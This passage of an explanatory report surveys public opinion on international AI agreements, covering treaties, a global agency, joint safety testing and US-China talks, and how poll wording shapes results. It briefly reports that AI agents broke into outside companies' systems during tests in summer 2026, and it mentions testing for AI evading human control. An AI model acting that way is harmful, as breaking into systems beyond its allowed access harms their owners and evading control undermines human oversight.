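# Public opinion on international AI agreements and global governance

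## What international AI agreements could involve and how opinion on them is measured

An international AI agreement is any arrangement between states, legally binding or not, on how they develop, test or use artificial intelligence. Governments have made few such agreements, and none caps how capable a system a company may build. Pollsters have been asking the public about such agreements for several years. The meaning of the answers depends on what the proposal would commit a country to and how the pollster asked the question.

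### The proposals

Survey questions cover roughly five kinds of arrangement. The most demanding is a treaty with binding limits, which states must legally follow once they join. Some versions would limit development, for instance by capping the computing power used to train a single model, or by prohibiting systems far more capable than humans until scientists know how to control them. Others would limit military use, typically by banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. A cap on training would affect a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, while a weapons ban would restrict armed forces but not chatbots.

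A global AI agency would be a standing international body that sets rules for AI or inspects its development. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used to make bombs. The comparison is loose because the IAEA also promotes nuclear technology and cannot punish violators. It reports breaches to its governing board and to the United Nations Security Council. Survey respondents who hear "like the IAEA" may imagine a much stronger agency, or may have no particular agency in mind.

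Joint safety testing is a smaller commitment for governments because nobody has to stop building AI systems. Several countries test the systems together for dangerous behaviour, such as helping a user to make a weapon or evading human control, or they test separately and share the results.

The remaining two proposals differ from the others mainly in who takes part. One is a bilateral arrangement between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. The other is coordination among allies, such as the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea. Allies might agree on common safety standards, or on keeping advanced chips away from China, or both. A person who favours "working with other countries on AI" could therefore have in mind an alliance against China, the country whose participation a treaty would most need.

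### What exists at the end of 2026

In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. Its first meeting was to be held in Geneva over two days later that month, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

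Diplomats now discuss AI often but agree on little. UN General Assembly president Khalilur Rahman said that 128 delegations addressed it in the general debate of September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026). In November, an Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia had proposed the text, which supports the work of the panel and the Dialogue (Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). Such a split over who hosts the discussion suggests that a treaty with binding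 limits is still far off.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or limit what anyone may develop. The United States signed in 2024, but a country is not bound until it ratifies.

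The closest existing arrangement to joint safety testing is a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that examine advanced models. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union were among its founding members in 2024, but China did not join. Some of these founding members have since run trial tests together.

The United States and China have instead begun to talk directly. At a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers AI in three sentences. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article thought the new working groups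 could keep disputes from escalating.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a step towards joint testing, but comparing methods involves much less than giving a rival access to one's models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Both statements appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

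After another meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this and adds that the US Commerce Department had moved that same week to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Both governments are willing to discuss risk, but neither has accepted binding limits on what its companies build.

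### Reciprocity, verification and enforcement

Any limit on AI between rival countries raises problems familiar from nuclear arms control. One is reciprocity, the condition that a country accepts limits only if its rivals accept them too. For example, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which came into force in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, a limit neither would have accepted alone.

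Verification is how the parties to an agreement check on each other. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and they exchanged data on their missiles and bombers twice a year. Enforcement is the penalties or other consequences a party faces for breaking the agreement. New START had very little enforcement, and no court could fine Russia for a violation. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States responded by withholding its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026.

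Compliance is harder to check with AI in some respects. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but satellite images cannot show whether an officer weighs up a strike that a computer recommends or approves it out of habit. A cap on training might be easier to police because large data centres are hard to hide and chips can be counted, although inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were computing. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, also list enforcement among the obstacles to international rules on AI, along with the difficulty of compromise, the years that negotiation takes and the speed at which the technology changes.

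When a survey question refers only to "a treaty," respondents have to fill in these details themselves. Someone who assumes that China has signed and that inspectors are in place can give the opposite answer to someone who assumes that China will cheat, even if they agree on what a good agreement would look like.

### How a survey works

Pollsters question a sample, a small group used to represent the whole population. In the classic design, they select people at random, so that every adult has a known probability of being selected. Many online polls instead use panels of volunteers who have signed up to answer questions, often for a small payment.

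Samples never match the population exactly, so pollsters use weighting to correct for the differences they can measure. If people over 65 make up 20% of adults but 30% of respondents, the pollster gives each older person's answer a weight of 20/30, or 0.67, and everyone else's a weight of 80/70, or 1.14. This works if the older people who took part think like those who did not. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured. For example, people who like technology may be more willing to join an online panel, but no census records how common they are in the population.

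The margin of error describes how far a poll's result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* gives a certain answer, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points either way. About 95 of every 100 such samples would give a figure that close to the truth. For a group of 250 people within the sample, such as the members of one party, the margin doubles to 6.2 points. Weighting also widens the margin, though the simple correction above would raise it only from 3.1 to about 3.2 points. The formula is less justified for a volunteer panel, because its members were not chosen at random.

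The margin of error also doesn't reflect the effects of the question asked. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research on AI, traces most of the difficulties of measuring opinion to two decisions: whom to ask and what to ask them. A shorter article by Dreksler and colleagues adds that small differences in terminology can greatly change the answers. Official terms for the talks between the US and China already differ. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported, but the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to an "AI Dialogue". Two pollsters could use different official names for the same talks and lead respondents to think of quite different technologies.

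The level of support reported from a poll depends on how "don't know" answers are counted. In a hypothetical poll of 1,000 people, 450 favour a treaty, 250 oppose it and 300 have no view. Support is 45% among all respondents, or 64% among those with an opinion, and either figure could correctly be reported. If the "don't know" option is left out, people without a view will often answer anyway. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and many gave an opinion on it. Some answers about a subject as unfamiliar as data centre inspections presumably also come from people who had no view before they were asked.

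Dreksler and colleagues based their review on AI SHARE, a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. They describe the Global South as starkly underrepresented in the research. They also found few surveys that repeat the same question year after year, which makes trends hard to establish.

### Three ways of asking

In an approval question, respondents say whether they favour or oppose one proposal. The answers show which way people lean and reveal proposals that most of them reject outright. They are weak evidence of how much people care, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and some tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out.

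A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one option over others, such as national rules over international ones, or cooperating with China over trying to stay ahead of it. This reveals priorities, which an approval question misses. Its weakness is that the pollster chooses the options, and people may want more than one. The US government is currently both cooperating and competing with China, but a respondent who wants it to do both can express only half of that view.

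In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns respondents to read different versions of a proposal. Half the sample might read about a treaty with inspections and the other half about the same treaty without them. Because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large enough gap between their answers can be attributed to the inspections. A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Experiments are the best tool for finding out what makes people accept or refuse binding limits, but they need many respondents. If 1,000 respondents are split into two halves, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 6 percentage points, so the experiment can easily miss smaller effects. Experiments also measure the change in support between versions rather than the overall level, so inspections might raise support by ten points and still leave the treaty short of a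 majority. In addition, the public would hear about a real treaty during a political argument that a questionnaire can't reproduce.

The three methods can therefore give conflicting results without any of them being wrong. The same person may approve of a treaty, rank it below beating China, and stop supporting it after learning that China will not sign.

### Whether opinion matters for a treaty

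Ratification is the formal route by which public opinion could affect an international AI agreement. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and those senators answer to voters. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiation as a game played at two tables, one abroad and one at home, in which leaders can sign only what the domestic side will accept. Politicians can also lose votes by backing an unpopular agreement or blocking a popular one. Public support may also help with compliance, since a government finds it harder to quietly abandon an agreement that its citizens value. This effect on compliance depends on a free press and a political opposition, so it would presumably constrain the United States more than China, which is a problem for anyone who insists on reciprocity.

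Dreksler and colleagues argue more broadly that AI governance that ignores public opinion risks losing both legitimacy and effectiveness. The history of arms control offers some support. In 1982 around a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and five years later Ronald Reagan, who had opposed the freeze, signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the treaty was due to the protesters and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev.

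The treaty banning all nuclear tests was popular with the American public, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, largely along party lines. The defeat did not become a major issue in the next election. Few people follow treaties closely. Presidents also conclude most American international agreements without a Senate ratification vote, and the AI incident channel with China did not need one.

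Opinion may also follow politicians' positions. John Zaller, another political scientist, argued in 1992 that people take many of their views from leaders on their own side once those leaders begin to disagree in public. An AI treaty that nobody has yet signed is still a fairly abstract idea. Once one party's president endorses a particular text and the other party attacks it, support could divide in a way that earlier polls did not show.

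On balance, public opinion seems to limit which treaties governments can make more than it pushes them to make treaties. A large majority in favour helps by giving a government permission to negotiate, but it does not oblige the government to do so. That would require a fair number of people to care enough about the treaty to change their vote, which approval questions do not measure.

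## Polls that ask people to approve or reject a treaty or joint testing

The clearest approval question about an AI treaty comes from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that surveys Americans on foreign policy every year. In September 2023 it asked whether the United States should participate in a treaty that limits the development of AI and its uses for military purposes. Friedhoff's *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements* reports that 70% were in favour, including 78% of Democrats, 67% of Republicans and 66% of independents. Ipsos ran the survey from 7 to 18 September with a large sample of 3,242 adults and a margin of error of 2 points. The sample was of good quality because Ipsos recruits its panel at random by postal address instead of taking volunteers.

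The wording makes it unclear what these respondents had in mind. If "for military purposes" applies only to "uses", the treaty would also limit civilian development, such as work on chatbots. If it applies to the whole phrase, the treaty is an arms control agreement, which is roughly how Friedhoff's introduction describes it. Many respondents presumably thought of weapons. Other polls also find majorities for limits on military AI. Dreksler and colleagues cite a YouGov poll of July 2023 in which 60% of US voters supported international regulation of military AI, similar to that of nuclear weapons, after reading an argument for and an argument against. In a University of Maryland survey, 74% favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons, also after arguments on both sides. The Council's 70% is therefore weak evidence that Americans would approve a cap on the computing power a company may use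 to train a model.

The Council asked about four other agreements in the same survey, so readers can compare the answers.

| Agreement | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | 74% | – | – | – | small |
| Treaty limiting AI | 70% | 78% | 66% | 67% | 11 points |
| Paris climate agreement | 68% | 88% | – | 45% | 43 points |
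| Pacific trade pact (CPTPP) | 66% | 76% | 65% | 56% | 20 points |
| Iran nuclear deal | 63% | 74% | 61% | 55% | 19 points |

The AI treaty's 70% support is close to the 68% average for the other four agreements. Roughly two-thirds of Americans seem willing to join almost any international agreement that a pollster describes in a sentence, whether it concerns trade, war crimes or Iranian uranium. Much of the support for the AI treaty may reflect this general goodwill toward such agreements. Only 14% of respondents named AI as their top concern among possible threats to humanity, and Friedhoff noted that no such AI treaty was under discussion.

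The small party gap is more unusual. At 11 points, it is about a quarter of the gap on Paris, and Republicans answered almost exactly as independents did. This could mean that the parties' voters agree about AI, or that no prominent politician had yet given them a reason to disagree.

Comparing the 70% closely with figures from other pollsters would be risky, because polls on nearly the same proposal can differ by fifteen points. Dreksler and colleagues list two American polls from early 2023 about a federal agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Monmouth University found 55% in favour in January, and another team found 70% in April, including people who only leaned towards yes.

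### Treaties to ban superintelligence

Campaign groups have asked about a stricter treaty that would prohibit AI more capable than humans. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports 60% support in the UK for an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, based on a YouGov poll conducted on 18 and 19 October 2023. ControlAI wants such a ban, and a poll's sponsor usually has a say in the questions. The release does not report how many people opposed the treaty.

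Support was higher among people who had voted to leave the European Union (69%) than among those who had voted to remain (60%), even though a treaty also means giving up some national control. Age may partly explain this. Leave voters were older on average, and in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an American survey, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. Leave voters may also have objected to the European Union in particular rather than to treaties in general.

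The word "treaty" seems to have made little difference to the British answers. In the same ControlAI poll, 60% thought that public policy should prevent AI from gaining superhuman abilities, in a question that didn't mention other countries. YouGov polled 2,344 UK adults for the group again in January 2025. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60% supported prohibiting smarter-than-human AI, this time as one of a set of domestic measures. Most likely, respondents were judging the technology and gave little thought to who would prohibit it. If so, the treaty figure reflects opinion on superintelligence much more than opinion on international agreements.

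In the United States, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which also campaigns against superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers can show that it is safe. Its online summary gives a similar figure, 64%, for people who think that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or should never be developed. That total combines two positions that would lead to different treaties, a conditional moratorium and a permanent ban. In an August 2023 poll, which Dreksler and colleagues attribute to the AI Literacy Lab, 57% of Americans wanted to halt AI development until there was a global framework for its ethics.

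Approval of a ban can depend heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules for advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from volunteer online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Some questions offered a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. When the other option was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the other option was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

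The institute interprets the first result more as a rejection of leaving AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. That seems right, and it applies to the British treaty figure too. People asked only about a treaty banning superintelligence may assume that the alternative is to do nothing. If YouGov had also offered an agreement on compulsory testing, many of the 60% would probably have preferred it.

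### Safety testing at home and across borders

The main international poll on testing took place just before the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. For the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, the polling company Deltapoll interviewed 1,090 to 1,164 adults online in each of nine countries from 9 to 13 October: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The centre was part of the British government, which had an interest in the answers because it was about to announce its own AI Safety Institute.

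One question was whether independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. Disagreement was 6% in the UK and 7% in the United States. The question did not mention other countries, so a respondent who wanted purely national testing could agree with it.

Deltapoll also asked about a government-backed AI safety institute that would evaluate powerful systems. Support ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy. Published accounts differ on whether the institute was meant to be international. The British government's summary does not describe it that way, and a reader would assume it was a national body. Dreksler and colleagues, citing the same survey, refer to an "international government-backed AI safety institute", with 62% support in the UK and 52% in the United States. If they are right, this is the closest a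 large poll has come to asking about joint safety testing. However, neither account covers the hard parts of testing with a rival, namely which countries would take part and whether foreign officials would get access to a country's own models.

In the three countries with published figures for both questions, support for the institute was lower than support for testing by independent experts, by 8 points in Japan, 14 in the UK and 21 in the United States. Some of this gap may come from the question format, since it is easier to agree that experts should test AI than to support creating an organisation. The words "government-backed" may also have put people off, particularly in the United States. Joint testing between states would almost certainly involve governments, so the lower figures are the better guide to public support for it.

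Fear of AI does not explain the pattern across countries very well. In Singapore and Italy, more people thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks than the reverse, yet Singapore tied for the highest support for expert testing and Italy had the highest support for an institute. More Japanese respondents saw AI as mainly risky, but Japan came last on both. People can want testing because they are afraid of a technology, or because they hope to use it and want it to work. Because of the second motive, countries might agree on testing more easily than on a ban, since a country doesn't have to share its neighbours' fears to take part. However, all nine countries are fairly rich democracies or close American partners, and China was not included. For most of the world, the best evidence is the KPMG and University of Melbourne survey, which covered international rules more generally.

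In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, more Americans supported mandatory safety testing before release (71%, with 13% opposed) than coordinating with allies on standards (55%, with 26% opposed). Coordination was the least popular of the 15 measures for which the institute compares the parties, and the only one without a Republican majority, at 49%. The survey included about 339 Republicans, so the margin of error for that figure is at least 5 points, and a slim majority could easily have been in favour. Democratic support was not much higher, at 55%. Since overall support was also 55%, support among independents must have been around 60%, which is a little surprising.

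The coordination question added other countries, but it also replaced testing with "standards", which may sound bureaucratic. Comparing it with the testing question therefore doesn't isolate the effect of involving other countries. A survey experiment could do so by varying only whether the US government tests alone or with other countries.

British respondents have been more consistent in wanting governments to do more together. In both September 2023 and March 2024, Ipsos found that 64% of them thought international governments were doing too little to regulate AI. Dreksler and colleagues write that the public doubts whether countries can work together effectively on AI safety, so some of these respondents wanted cooperation they did not expect to get.

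### Polls taken since the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' computer systems during tests, and several organisations polled Americans about AI soon afterwards. Their main results concern the pace of development, human control and what the US government should do. No pollster appears to have asked since then whether the United States should join an AI treaty or test models jointly with other countries, so it is unknown whether the incidents changed the Chicago Council's 70% figure.

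The new polls do show strong support for restraining AI development at home. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also finds that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

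A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC had similar results. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64% described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow".

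Outright opposition to superintelligence was somewhat lower. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82% had agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The wording of the June question is a simpler explanation for the difference than the incidents, which are unlikely to have made people more relaxed. That question allowed companies to go ahead once they could demonstrate control, so even people who want superintelligence could agree with it.

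One before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in March and September 2026 whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. The question is a poor measure of reactions to the incidents because a break-in at a technology company does not affect most people's daily lives. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the summer's incidents greatly increased support for a treaty.

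### Missing costs, rivals and inspectors

The Chicago Council's question does not mention any downside to joining, any other country that would have to join, or anyone who would verify compliance. Dreksler and colleagues similarly complain that polls on AI regulation tend not to present the trade-offs. A few American polls do include one of the details missing from the Council's question, though usually when asking about domestic policy.

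How much a stated drawback matters depends on who it would affect. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development in its question, and 86% were still in favour. Slower development would mostly affect companies, and many respondents wanted it anyway, so they may not have seen it as a drawback. Opinion is more divided when the drawback is falling behind another country. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll of September 2026 in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk.

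Not every poll finds this split. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI, even if the United States might lose its lead. Voters may find "stricter rules" easier to accept than "slowing down". Together, the two polls suggest that support falls well below 86% if it means losing to China, but may still be around half or slightly more. A treaty that China had also signed would reduce this risk, but neither poll asked about one.

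America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling organisation, found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI development. The figure was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats. Only 4% trusted the party a great deal.

This result can be combined with the Chicago Council's to estimate the minimum share of adults who favour a treaty but do not trust China to comply with it. If 70% favour the treaty and 74% do not trust China to comply, that share is at least 44%, because the 30% who do not favour the treaty can account for at most 30 of the 74 points. For Republicans, the same calculation with 67% and 82% gives at least 49%. These numbers are rough because the two polls used different samples and wordings, but the overlap is too large to be explained by those differences.

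People may hold both views for several reasons. Some may think a treaty that is sometimes broken is better than none, as many people think about speed limits. Others may have pictured an agreement among allies, or one with inspections strict enough to make trust unnecessary. Still others may not have thought of China when the Council asked about a treaty. Only this last group would be likely to change their answer if the question mentioned China, and approval polls cannot measure its size.

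There is even less evidence on how inspections would affect support, because none of the treaty questions describes how anyone would check compliance. Inspections could raise support by making cheating harder, or lower it by letting foreigners into American data centres.

### Whether approval would survive a political fight

Republican support for the Paris agreement fell from 56% in 2016 to 36% in 2017, the year Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave. Friedhoff attributes the gap between the parties partly to the messages of Republican leaders. He also mentions that few Republicans consider climate change a critical threat (16% in 2023, compared with 82% of Democrats). The leaders' messages seem to explain the fall better, because Republicans were already much less worried about the climate than Democrats in 2016, when most Republicans still supported the agreement.

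A fall of the same size would take Republican support for an AI treaty from 67% to 47%. If Republicans make up about 30% of adults, national support would drop by only 6 points, to 64%. Overall support for the Paris Agreement similarly changed little, from 71% in 2016 to 68% in 2023. A comfortable national majority can therefore hide the loss of one party's voters. That loss matters in the United States because Senate ratification in practice requires votes from both parties.

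Republican leaders have already begun to take positions. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the Trump administration opposes working with other countries on global AI standards but sees possible benefits in cooperating on some issues. The article was published in June 2026, the same month the AI Policy Institute found 49% of Republicans in favour of coordinating with allies. That is lower than the Council's 67%, but the questions are too different to show whether support is starting to decline as it did for the Paris Agreement. Trump has since agreed to an AI dialogue with Xi Jinping, which gives Republican voters a signal in favour of cooperation.

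Unlike with climate change, Democratic and Republican voters agree about much of the danger from AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI. This should make it harder for a politician to persuade Republicans that a treaty solves an imaginary problem, although a politician could still argue that the treaty favours China. Voters in the two parties disagree more about jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. A treaty debate focused on protecting jobs would probably divide the parties more than one focused on keeping AI under control.

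Those who take the approval figures more seriously can point to the International Criminal Court as evidence that public support for an international body can last for two decades without help from the government. In the Council's surveys, 71% of Americans favoured joining the court in 2002 and 74% in 2023, with little change in between and little difference between the parties. Support held even though Republican administrations were openly hostile to the court. George W. Bush's government renounced the American signature in 2002, and Trump's imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020.

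The example is good evidence that such answers are not random and that leaders do not always change them, but weaker evidence that respondents are committed to them. The Council describes a court that tries people for war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity if their own country will not. It does not mention that the defendants could be American soldiers, which was Washington's main objection. The stable answers are therefore to a question that leaves out the main drawback, much as the AI treaty question does. The United States has never joined the court, and that does not seem to have hurt any president in an election.

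The other two agreements suggest that Republican support can grow after starting low or falling. Trump pulled the United States out of the Pacific trade pact in 2017 and the Iran deal in 2018. Republican support for the trade pact's successor rose from 44% in 2018 to 56% in 2023, and support for the Iran deal rose from 45% in 2015 to a record 55% in 2023. By then neither agreement was a central issue in American politics, which may have made it easier for Republicans to approve of them. An AI treaty would probably be a prominent issue, because the Senate would vote on it when debate was most intense. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters also expected AI to become a more important political issue.

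## Polls that ask who should oversee AI, including a global agency

In September 2026, 91% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. But Americans agree much less on who should write and enforce them. When a poll allows only one answer, no institution gets a majority, and international bodies have ranked anywhere from near the bottom to near the top.

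### Who should be most responsible for regulation

The lowest figure for international oversight comes from the Chicago Council and Ipsos, which asked 1,022 US adults at the end of June 2025 who should be most responsible for regulating advanced technology. Smeltz and El Baz report in *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* that 5% chose international organisations. Another 26% chose a consortium of researchers and academics, 21% the federal government, 7% technology companies, 4% state governments and 2% local governments.

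These shares add up to 65%. Most of the remaining 35% presumably had no view, since 37% of respondents did not know enough to say whether there is too much or too little regulation. Excluding everyone who didn't pick a body raises the figure for international organisations only from 5% to about 8%. Chance doesn't explain the low figure either, because the margin of error on 5% in a sample of this size is about 1.4 points. The question covered AI together with quantum computing, which 79% of respondents were unfamiliar with. This may have affected the answers, since people might be more inclined to leave a technology to specialists if they have barely heard of it.

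Some of the 95% of Americans who did not put international organisations first may still want them to have a smaller role in overseeing AI, but the Council did not ask about this. The same survey did find such a group for state and local governments. Only 6% of respondents put these governments first, yet 43% opposed a law that would stop them from regulating AI for ten years, while 27% supported it. At least 37% of adults therefore wanted states and localities to remain free to regulate AI without making them most responsible for it.

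The 5% is also compatible with the 70% who favoured an AI treaty in the Council's 2023 survey, because treaties usually leave most of the regulating to national governments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, each member country passes its own laws against chemical weapons, and an international organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to check that country's chemical plants. Someone who wanted the same arrangement for AI could reasonably answer that the federal government should be most responsible.

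### Who should manage and operate advanced AI

RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults a few months earlier, in March and April 2025, and found a different ranking. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents chose one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above.

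"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who picked a form of governance, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private partnership. Each was more popular than the US government and private firms, which had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is probably right for many respondents, since the list had no "don't know" option. But people who distrust every institution on the list, or who don't want anyone to operate such systems, would naturally choose it too. Such distrust is common. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. People without a view might come to support a global agency after hearing more about it, but those who distrust all large institutions would probably have little reason to make an exception.

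Very few respondents can have chosen "none of the above" because they thought AI needed no supervision. When respondents were asked how important it is for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable systems, 78% gave a rating of 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave a 10. The question mentioned the US government and non-profit organisations as examples of a responsible entity, so the high ratings do not show that respondents want international oversight.

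The strong showing of multinational partnerships is more surprising because respondents had already answered questions about national rivalry, which might have pushed them towards the US government. In those questions, 72% rated the importance of the United States being the world leader in AI at 6 or more, and the same share rated their concern about China taking the lead that highly. Sargent and colleagues find that the most worried respondents did lean towards the US government, but not enough of them to put it first. However, the partnership option did not name any members, so respondents could have wanted both American leadership and a partnership with countries such as Britain and Japan.

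### Why the two surveys disagree

In the Council's survey, the federal government had about four times the support of international organisations, but in RAND's, a multinational partnership had more support than the US government. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much between April and June, so the surveys' questions must explain most of the difference.

| | Smeltz and El Baz | Sargent and colleagues |
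|---|---|---|
| Task | Regulating advanced technology | Managing and operating increasingly capable AI |
| Basis for choosing | Who should be most responsible | Whom respondents trust most |
| International option | International organisations | A multinational partnership |
| Options missing from the other list | Researchers and academics; state and local governments | Both partnerships; a foreign government; no oversight; none of the above |
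| Most popular answer | Researchers and academics (26%) | None of the above |

A regulator makes rules for the companies that build AI, while an operator runs the systems itself. CERN, the European physics laboratory, operates a particle collider on behalf of its member countries but doesn't regulate anyone. A person could want a laboratory like that to run the most powerful AI and still want Congress to write the rules for everyone else. Sargent and colleagues had sensible reasons for asking about operating. They thought the public would find it easier to think about than governance structures, and many proposals for governing AI would restrict who may run the most capable systems. But the result is better evidence of what people think about a shared AI project than about a global regulator, even though the paper presents it as showing who they think should oversee AI.

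The names of the international options also have different connotations. "International organisations" probably makes people think of the United Nations and other permanent bodies that the United States does not control. In a "partnership", the United States would be a partner, quite possibly the senior one. "Multinational" is also ambiguous, because a multinational is usually a company. The paper itself uses the word this way when it describes some older respondents as supporting AI "managed by multinationals". Some people may have pictured a firm such as Microsoft or Siemens. Private firms were a separate option, so this confusion is unlikely to explain the whole result, but the size of its effect is unknown.

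The two surveys also offered different options. The most popular answer in the Council's survey, a consortium of researchers, was not on RAND's list. People who wanted researchers in charge would have had to choose something else, and a partnership may have seemed the closest match. The Council, in turn, did not offer a partnership of any kind. In both surveys the leading substantive answer was a group of institutions or people working together, which suggests that many Americans don't want any one government or company to control AI alone. International organisations also have many members, but people may see them as distant bureaucracies.

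Finally, a person may consider regulation the federal government's job, because only governments can pass laws and fine companies, but not trust it to do the job well. Asking about trust rather than responsibility makes legal authority matter less and reputation matter more, which would help almost any alternative to the federal government.

All of these differences affect the results in the same direction, and two surveys are not enough to separate their effects. A survey experiment could do so by varying both the task and the name of the international option.

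### Developing AI with allies

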